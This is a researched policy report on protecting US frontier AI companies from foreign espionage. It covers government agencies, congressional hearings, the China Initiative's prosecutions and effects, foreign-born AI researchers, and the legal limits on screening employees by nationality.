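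Anthropic shares the full version of its security roadmap with its board and all full-time employees, so many people can notice if the company falls behind on its promises. But a foreign service could learn the parts that Anthropic hides from attackers through any one of those employees.

Independent reviewers could examine confidential information without publishing it. Anthropic's policy aims to have outside experts review its risk reports, and the company has promised to bring in independent evaluators with deeper access than usual. These reviewers focus mainly on the dangers posed by the models, however, and may not be qualified to judge whether a server would withstand an attack by a state.

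Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that a filter meant to block misuse had a gap the company didn't notice for eleven months, according to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That filter doesn't protect the weights, but admitting to the gap makes the company more believable when it describes its other defences, even though it may have further gaps it hasn't found. Huxiu reported that testers needed only 12 hours to reach meeting notes and salary data through an outside supplier's system that Anthropic used. If so, the test revealed more about the company's weak points than a list of controls could.

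Criminal cases have given the public its most detailed independent evidence of how AI companies protect themselves. Prosecutors described Google's logs and badge records in Ding's indictment, and the complaint against Alfozan lists when OpenAI's cameras filmed him. But such cases involve only people who were caught, and a leading intelligence service that copied a company's model weights would try to leave no evidence.

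## What the US government does against technology theft

AI companies can secure their buildings and monitor their networks, but only the government can arrest a spy, freeze a foreign company's assets or intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. No single agency is responsible for protecting AI companies. The Trump administration prefers to help them rather than impose rules, and former officials have told Congress that the agencies supposed to help are behind.

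### Who does what

| Body | Main role | What it can do for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates espionage and trade secret theft inside the United States | Warn it about threats and investigate a suspected thief |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes | Bring charges, and ask the court to keep the stolen secrets confidential at trial |
| Commerce Department | Controls exports of sensitive technology | Restrict a foreign firm's access to American technology |
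| National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies | Collect intelligence on foreign states | Describe how foreign hackers work and whom they are targeting |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce's standards institute, NIST | Tests AI models and writes guidance | Measure what a model could do if someone stole it |

The FBI's public advice is usually general. On 5 December 2026 it warned that hackers had been using AI against government bodies and other critical sectors since at least October. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the bureau did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted. It recommended looking for suspicious network activity, fixing security flaws and preventing unauthorised access, all of which a frontier AI company should already be doing.

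More specific information is often classified, so officials can give it only to people with a security clearance who need it. They can clear an executive for a single briefing, but the executive can't repeat the details to the engineers who would have to fix the problem. If the information came from a source inside a foreign intelligence service, an agency may tell the company nothing, because a sudden change in the company's defences could expose the source.

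Other limits on disclosure protect people and businesses. Prosecutors generally can't disclose what a grand jury has heard, and federal employees commit a crime if they reveal one company's trade secrets to another without authorisation. The FBI also has good reason not to tell an employer whom it suspects, because the suspicion may be wrong, and firing an actual spy would alert the foreign intelligence service. Jensen Huang testified that nobody had warned him about Alice Huang, although officials had briefed the president. This suggests that even the head of a very valuable company may not be warned.

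In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (number 14409), Trump refused to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". The order directed agencies to work with AI companies on finding and fixing software flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it also gave agencies, including NIST and the NSA, until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government.

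The second document, the memorandum NSPM-11, deals more directly with spying. Trump signed it on 5 June and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported. Agencies are to form partnerships with willing companies and help them vet staff, which could be valuable because agencies can check applicants' names against intelligence files that employers cannot see. But the 15 addressees of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) do not include the commerce secretary, whose department controls exports and tests AI models.

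President Trump's national security memorandum on AI requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Many people took this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A company in such a dispute may hesitate to show the government its security weaknesses.

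### The hearing of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 four former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The committee was reviewing how threats had changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the hearing also covered drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns.

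Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because the government no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism after 2001 had taken resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms.

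Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that AI would change how agencies detect human spies as well as hackers. He also criticised the Trump administration for relaxing limits on chip exports to China and called for much tougher action against smuggling. Tougher action would make stolen secrets less useful to China, though it wouldn't prevent their theft.

The fourth witness, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said many states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. Jones, in *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony, made several proposals for the security system as a whole:

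- Congress should renew Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas. It had lapsed on 12 June, although some collection could continue for a time under existing court approvals.
- Fusion centres, where local and federal agencies share information, should cover threats from foreign states.
- Congress should pass stronger laws against foreign agents who harass or watch people in the United States.
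- Congress should review the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, and consider abolishing it.

Section 702 matters most for AI companies, because an agency could learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service was interested in a particular engineer. The case for new laws on foreign agents is less clear, because prosecutors could already charge the Russian accused of following Palantir's employees with stalking and acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

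The witnesses had inside knowledge of the agencies, but those who spoke about AI companies gave judgements, not figures for staff, missed warnings or thefts. McMaster's explanation also fits the years just after 2001 better than later years. The FBI's economic espionage cases linked to China multiplied in the decade to 2020, so it had moved some of its attention back to espionage.

The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, had already agreed that the agencies were behind. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) cited "significant gaps in the federal counterintelligence posture" when he announced a separate hearing for 15 July on what individual states were doing. The witnesses included Mike Sena, who runs the fusion centre for Northern California.

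In his opening statement (*Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Hearing*, 2026), House Intelligence Committee Chairman Crawford repeated Christopher Wray's figure of one new China-related case every 12 hours, which Wray was already using in early 2022. Crawford can see classified figures and may know the current number, but the public debate still relies on one that is more than four years old.

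Crawford mainly criticises how US counterintelligence is organised. At a later hearing, he described a decentralised system in which "parochial agency interests, not national interests, determine strategy", according to the House Intelligence Committee. The U.S. Congress' bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, included sections that would establish a National Counterintelligence Center. Such a centre could decide which agency should warn an AI company, but it would not by itself add investigators.

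Recent executive orders require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies. Defense One noted that AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework in July.

### The strike force and the dispute over FBI staffing

The Justice and Commerce departments founded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, a year after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, its programme against Chinese economic espionage. The strike force assigned prosecutors, FBI agents and Commerce's export investigators to the same cases. This helps because a thief may break both trade secret and export laws, and the evidence may be split between a company's computer logs and a shipping agent's records.

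The strike force announced its first five cases in May 2023. Two were about trade secrets, and one of those was against Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of taking source code for self-driving cars. The other three involved alleged attempts to obtain goods or technology for Russia or Iran. The departments also coordinated the first charges against Linwei Ding through the strike force in 2024.

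It had brought charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS' summary of a New York Times investigation published on 2 December 2026. Six people told the newspaper that the Trump administration had since disbanded it. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology from foreign adversaries.

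That reply neither confirms the disbanding nor explains it. What it does say is accurate, since the government imposed sanctions over Google's secrets in October and charged the Russian accused of following Palantir's employees in November. But different departments took those actions, and the strike force existed to make departments work together. The best way to tell whether closing it did any harm would be to compare the number of joint cases before and after, but the 25 cases cover only the period before.

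In October 2026 the FBI also denied a claim that its counterintelligence squads, the field office teams that do this work, were short of staff. A shortage would be serious, because following one suspect around the clock can take more than a dozen people in shifts. Agents busy with known suspects also have less time to visit companies and look for new suspects.

Recent arrests don't settle the dispute. The FBI acted quickly against Abdulrahman Alfozan, but OpenAI staff had found the recorder. Google likewise found Ding's uploads, and a Palantir employee reported the man following her. These cases show that the FBI can respond when someone reports a problem, but they provide little evidence of how many agents are looking for spies whom nobody has noticed.

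### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Its work isn't limited to hypothetical machines much smarter than people. An executive order has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why the FBI's December warning referred to "SI-enabled" attacks.

Trump had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). On 29 September the White House had also presented an executive order and an accord with the industry. At the presentation, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

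The Super Intelligence Force is tasked with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead in AI, according to a post by Trump quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He added that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. This could include stopping spies, but Trump didn't say so in the announcement.

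Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members also include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). This range of groups suggests that the force will address AI policy in general, although Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies.

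The group's legal basis is unclear, because the reports of its creation rely on Trump's post rather than a statute or a founding order. A president can make officials coordinate their work without a new law, but a group formed that way has only the powers its members already hold, so it could not, for example, require an AI company to accept inspections.

The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026), it is meant to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology. IANS described its targets as foreign states, criminal groups and others who misuse advanced AI. Misusing a model is a different problem from stealing one, and it isn't clear whether the task force will take over any of the strike force's work on theft.

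### Should AI companies follow the rules for defence contractors?

A company that wants classified defence work must let the government check who owns and controls it. Its senior managers and the staff who handle secrets need security clearances, which normally go only to American citizens. The company must also report suspicious contacts, accept government security reviews and run a programme to detect insider threats. If it doesn't meet these requirements, it can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

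These rules don't apply to most of an AI company's work. The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can restrict information about them even if a private person works it out alone. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to treat model weights similarly. The law would also need a new penalty, since losing government contracts matters less to a company that earns most of its money from other customers.

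The best argument for mandatory rules is that a company pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If China's armed forces obtained a model that could break into American networks, the victims would include people who had never dealt with its developer. Competition further reduces the incentive to spend on security, which is why Anthropic won't commit alone to the level of security it recommends for the whole industry. If a rule applied to every American developer, none would fall behind the others by following it.

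Mandatory reporting would also produce better evidence. Defence contractors have to report suspicious approaches, so the government can count those approaches. For AI companies, the best public figure is still one Google employee's estimate.

Applying defence contractors' security rules to American AI companies would disrupt their work and might not prevent theft. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers these companies depend on and delay work for those who qualified. AI companies also change their systems much faster than the government usually changes its standards. Defence contractors have suffered serious thefts despite the rules, and American officials believe China has stolen data on military aircraft. Companies that fear punishment may also be slower to admit a break-in.

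David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, testified at the later hearing on the security system that the United States should not turn every promising start-up into "a classified defense contractor". In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he proposed that the government identify companies whose technology had become important enough to attract Chinese intelligence. It would offer each of them a named contact, information about threats, and voluntary security assessments. Companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts would have stricter duties.

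Feith was more demanding about frontier AI companies. They would get classified intelligence and help with vetting, but would have to meet "serious standards" for access to sensitive systems, monitoring, and responding to break-ins. He did not say who would check the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them. Depending on those details, his plan could end up close to either side of the debate.

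In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), Crawford called for fewer barriers between intelligence agencies and the police, but said the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states. This balance would be especially difficult at AI companies, because they hold the private conversations of many users. An inspector checking how a company guards its model weights has no reason to read those conversations, and a law on inspections could make that explicit.

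At OpenAI, voluntary cooperation with the FBI failed after the 2023 break-in but worked after the recorder was discovered. This suggests starting with a law that requires frontier AI companies to report serious break-ins confidentially. Such a law would have covered the 2023 break-in, and it is a smaller step than requiring clearances for researchers.

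## The China Initiative and the debate over foreign-born researchers

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute people who took American technology and trade secrets for China's benefit. The department ended it in February 2022, after several cases against university professors had collapsed and many scientists of Chinese descent had said they felt under suspicion. The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 brought a similar dispute to AI companies, over whether nationality should affect whom they hire and how closely they monitor employees.

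### How the programme worked

The department's National Security Division led the work. According to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative research institute, it targeted trade secret theft, hacking, economic espionage, risky Chinese investments and covert attempts to influence American politics. Officials also visited companies and universities to warn them. The US Department of Justice justified the focus on one country in *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), stating that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

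Most of the academics charged were not accused of spying or stealing. Their cases usually began with a federal grant application, which requires professors to list other jobs and funding. Some had left out a post or a grant in China, and prosecutors argued that the omission was fraud because it had tricked the agency into paying. *DOJ's "China Initiative" Falters* (2021), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that officials still used "the language of spy craft" for these cases.

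Prosecutors had to prove that the professor meant to deceive the agency and that the omission was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. Both were hard to prove because the disclosure rules were often unclear.

The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the counts differ. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with at least 150 defendants by December 2021, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). The magazine counted charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government, in 19 of the cases (25 percent). Another 23 (30 percent) concerned research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties to China. The Heritage Foundation counted 16 prosecutions for trade secret theft or economic espionage and 12 for fraud on universities or grant agencies.

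By either count, a large share of the China Initiative's cases concerned paperwork rather than espionage. About three-quarters of all its cases had not led to a conviction by the end of 2021. Critics often cite this figure, but it is misleading because most of those cases were still pending, many of them against people living abroad whom American courts could not reach.

### How the cases against Chen, Hu and Tao ended

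Gang Chen, an American citizen born in China, studies heat transfer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, which funded his research, and with failing to report a Chinese bank account. They dropped every charge a year later, after Energy officials told them that the grant form did not require Chen to disclose the affiliations.

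Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused him of concealing a part-time post in Beijing to get money from NASA, which Congress has barred from funding joint work with China. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted passing on false information about him. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu that September. NASA had received the research it paid for, and the judge found no evidence that Hu had intended to cheat it. The university had dismissed him but later gave him his job back.

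The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took the longest. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with hiding a position at a Chinese university, and a jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September, again because the agencies funding the research had received the work they paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the last conviction because it found that the statement, which Tao had made on a form for his university, could not have affected any funding decision.

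Seven such prosecutions had failed by September 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the newspaper that the bureau and the Justice Department were under pressure to produce indictments.

Other grant cases succeeded. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his ties to China and leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. But the analyst Emily Weinstein argued that classing his case as espionage "does more harm than good", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. She wanted the department to handle research integrity separately. An agency can correct a careless form or withhold a grant, but a professor who faces prison for the same form has good reason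 to avoid Chinese colleagues altogether.

### Why the department closed it, and what came back

According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics* (2025), the department said it was ending the programme because the initiative drained resources from other national security work, discouraged research collaboration and damaged public confidence. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said his review had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping cases by country had made the department appear to hold people with ties to China to a different standard.

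Nearly nine in ten of the defendants that MIT Technology Review identified were of Chinese heritage, so any mistakes fell mostly on one group. This proportion doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased, because a programme about China's government will involve many people with connections to China. But if investigators search only one group's grant forms for omissions, they will find omissions only in that group, even if all scientists are equally careless.

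The department continued to prosecute thefts for China's benefit, including Linwei Ding's. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to bring back a programme much like the China Initiative, but the bill did not become law.

The law firm WilmerHale reported in November 2025 that the Justice Department had revived the China Initiative's approach in another form, by investigating universities under the False Claims Act. This civil law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who submits a false claim for federal money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Professors can't be imprisoned under this law, but a university that could owe millions has a strong incentive to discourage even lawful ties to China.

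### What it did to scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, is the best-known study of the programme's effects. Its survey of university faculty of Chinese descent in the United States ran over the winter of 2021–22, the programme's last months, and received 1,304 replies.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
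|---|---|
| Found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with researchers or institutions in China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | Over a third |

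The 45 percent who avoided federal grants may be the most informative figure, because it measures what scientists did rather than how they felt. Prosecutors had built most of the university cases on grant applications, so scientists could avoid the risk of an error on the form by not applying.

The survey probably overstates the fear somewhat, because people worried about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Two of the researchers, Yu Xie and Xihong Lin, also chaired the data and research committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the programme. The survey had no comparison group, but another survey from 2021 did, and it found that 42 percent of Chinese scientists felt the government had racially profiled them, against about 9 percent of other scientists. General unease among academics can't easily explain such a large gap.

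Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had moved abroad. Their departures from the United States rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Most China-born scientists still intended to stay.

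The programme can't account for the whole rise. The number leaving had been growing for years, Chinese universities were improving and offering generous grants, and the pandemic separated many families. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites another Stanford study, which found that 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moved to China from any country in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Most of that period came before the China Initiative.

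The evidence of causation is stronger for lost collaboration. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, the economist Ruixue Jia and their colleagues studied life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating grant holders' foreign ties in 2018. American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists whose partners were in other countries. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected both groups, such as a general fall in funding.

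### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave than these figures suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere.

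The ten who left were unusually influential. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded companies. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang could not tell how many of the ten had left because of suspicion rather than for a better job or to be near family.

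American AI still depends heavily on people from abroad. Most people in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born in other countries, and immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups, according to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). In March 2026 The Economist examined a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025. About 35 percent of the authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and the same share had earned theirs in the United States.

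Frontier companies publish less than universities, so conference papers may not represent their staff. The Economist also found that 15 percent of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Those people included marketing, design and management staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. According to a leaked list of the researchers in Meta's Superintelligence Lab, half were from China.

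None of these figures measures nationality. Some people with a Chinese degree have been American citizens for decades, and some Chinese citizens studied only in the United States.

Newer researchers are increasingly staying in China. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the research institute Carnegie China traced the careers of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. The Economist used the same method as an earlier Paulson Institute study, so its figures are comparable with those for 2019 and 2022.

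| Conference year | In the US (Paulson, then The Economist) | In China (same) | In the US (Carnegie China) | In China (same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | not given | not given |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | 34% | 41% |

The two studies had very similar results even though they sampled different authors. Both may overstate China's lead, since Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and the best American researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their results secret.

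Ma described the change as both a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). China's AI industry now offers the kind of work that researchers once had to go abroad for, while the United States has made entry harder. Last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled workers.

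China has had little success in attracting researchers from elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). If the United States drove its foreign researchers away, it would therefore give up an advantage that China can't easily copy.

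People who want tighter limits can point to DeepSeek as evidence that America trains its rivals. The Hoover Institution found in June 2026 that the company's 80 researchers with American experience were its most cited, and that most of them were now in China. But 145 of the 271 researchers whose careers Hoover could trace had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions, so keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring most of these researchers.

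### The argument after the OpenAI arrest

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, argued in April 2026 for making it easier to keep foreign staff, six months before the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan. She called these workers a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship", according to the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). She estimated that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American.

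Her proposal may also improve security. An employee on an H-1B visa who loses their job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Visa holders may therefore hesitate to tell their employer that a foreign official has contacted them. A citizen has less to lose by reporting the contact and can apply for the clearance needed to receive classified warnings.

The day after officials announced the charge, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, again called for technology companies to focus on hiring Americans. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum openness and maximum naivete" towards foreign spying. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which excerpts the Post article, also reports that OpenAI staff discussed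 whether the Trump administration would now press the company not to hire foreigners, according to two employees who spoke anonymously.

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the company's dispute with the Defense Department. He was making the government's case in a lawsuit. A tie to China could mean anything from a job with a state company to a relative living there.

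Some members of Congress want formal limits on access, starting with the government's own laboratories. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to restrict Chinese citizens' access to the national laboratories. They have also introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access for people from rival states. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Chinese citizens made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year, which the senators called "systemic exposure". That figure measures opportunities, but not whether any visitor took anything or what the laboratories would have lost by turning them away.

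Past cases give limited support to hiring only citizens. Such a rule would have excluded Ding, but not Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who worked for Saudi Arabia while at Twitter. It would also have excluded Alfozan, who has not been convicted of any crime. According to his lawyer, Alfozan was weeks from becoming a citizen, after which the rule would no longer have excluded him.

### What employers may and may not do

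American law already requires companies to consider nationality in one situation. Under the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule covers discussing the technology or showing someone a drawing of it, as well as sharing a file.

If a chip company in California hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa as an engineer, it needs a licence before explaining any manufacturing process that it would need a licence to send to China. If the government refuses the licence, the company has to give the engineer other work or keep the process from them. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

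The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, and it does not cover published research. Export controls have focused on chips and chipmaking equipment, so the rule affects hardware engineers more than people improving AI training methods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them.

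Discrimination law limits how employers can screen foreign-born researchers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from rejecting or mistreating people because of their race or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also bars most employers from treating citizens, recent green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum differently in hiring because of their citizenship status. Employers can still require citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract demands it, so a company can reserve some classified defence work for Americans.

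| Job applicant | Licence needed to share technology controlled for China? | May the company prefer a citizen, if no law or contract requires one? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Often, but not as a cover for rejecting people by national origin |
| Chinese citizen with a recent green card | No | No |
| American citizen born in China | No | Not applicable; rejecting them for their birthplace is illegal |

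An AI company that followed Luckey's and Maguire's advice for every job would therefore probably break the law by turning away green-card holders. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 over a less severe practice. The Justice Department found that it had made green-card holders show a foreign passport before starting work, as part of its export-control checks. The department also sued SpaceX that year for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025 under the new administration.

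A company can lawfully ask staff in sensitive jobs about foreign contacts, travel and outside income, and act on the answers, as long as it asks all of them the same questions and not only those with Chinese names.

### Screening by nationality when spies are rare

A hypothetical AI company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are citizens of a rival state. Two of those 1,000 secretly work for a foreign government, as does one of the other 4,000. A citizen of the rival state is therefore eight times as likely to be a spy as any other employee. This assumption favours screening by nationality as much as its supporters could reasonably ask.

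If the company investigates everyone from the rival state, it investigates 1,000 people, 998 of them innocent, and misses one of the three spies. Suppose it instead investigates employees who repeatedly open files unrelated to their work, and this identifies 60 people, including two of the spies.

| Whom the company investigates | People investigated | Spies among them | Innocent people | Hours for each, from a total of 30,000 |
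|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the rival state | 1,000 | 2 | 998 | 30 |
| People opening unrelated files | 60 | 2 | 58 | 500 |

Both methods put two spies under investigation, but an investigator with 500 hours is much more likely to recognise one than an investigator with 30. Most of the people investigated are innocent either way, but under the second method investigators at least ask them to explain something they did.

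The company could still use nationality to decide which of the 60 to examine first. With these invented numbers, that would save some time. But a foreign service that knew about the practice could recruit someone from another country.

No one has published the rate at which Chinese citizens working in American technology commit espionage. The Justice Department's figure of 80 percent, sometimes mistaken for that rate, describes only the people prosecutors charged. Even if every economic espionage case concerned China, the people charged would be a tiny fraction of the Chinese scientists and engineers in the country.

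### One costly theft, and relatives abroad

Supporters of nationality screening can reply that it is justified even if it affects many innocent people, because one insider could take something worth billions of dollars or help a rival's armed forces. They can argue that an hour-long interview is a small burden compared with that harm, and that airports search millions of harmless passengers for the same reason.

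This is a good argument for light checks. Suppose again that a check costs $2,000 per employee and has a one in ten chance of exposing a spy, and that each spy would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage. Checking the 1,000 citizens of the rival state costs $2 million and prevents an average of $200 million in damage. Checking all 5,000 employees costs $10 million and prevents an average of $300 million, so the extra $8 million prevents another $100 million in damage. The case for checking everyone gets stronger as the harm a single insider can do increases. A company that can afford only some of the checks could begin with the people who can access its model weights, regardless of nationality.

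The calculation also leaves out the harm of driving people away. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. It held him under restrictions for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme. An AI researcher who goes home after being singled out likewise takes everything they remember with them.

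The concern about coercion is harder to answer. An authoritarian government can threaten an employee's parents, and an honest person may give in. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father from China to deliver the message. The case did not involve technology, but the same pressure could work on an engineer.

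This danger depends on where someone's relatives live and what the government there is willing to do, and citizenship is a poor guide to both. An engineer born in Ohio may have a wife whose parents live in Shanghai, while a Chinese colleague's whole family may have moved to California. A company would learn more by asking everyone in a sensitive job about close relatives abroad than by checking their citizenship.

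The person under threat is a victim and often the only one who knows about the threat, so the company has to make it safe for them to report it. It could temporarily move them to other work on full pay and bring in the FBI. Mulligan's faster path to citizenship would not protect parents in Shanghai, but it would let an engineer report a threat without fearing the loss of a visa.

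## What espionage concerns do to open research

Since 1985, American policy has been to leave university research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. That policy still stands, but it doesn't cover AI companies, which do much of the leading research in their field and publish less of it than they used to. Fear of foreign spies is one reason, though competition with each other seems to be a bigger one.

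### The 1985 rule and the duties added since

The Reagan administration set the federal policy on controlling research results in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike a company's proprietary research. If an agency wants to control the results of fundamental research it funds at a university, it has to classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

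The Reagan administration worried about Soviet spying, and intelligence studies had found that research at universities and federal laboratories was a small but significant target. But a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, had concluded that universities and open publication contributed little to the large flow of American technology to the Soviet Union. Restricting them would have greatly harmed science and stopped little of the loss.

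The directive allows other restrictions if a statute provides for them, so Congress can still limit unclassified research. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum also left the administration a loophole.

Universities have a practical reason to keep their work open. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that a project loses its status as fundamental research if it has limits on publication. A university that lets a sponsor veto a paper may therefore need an export licence before some foreign students can join the project.

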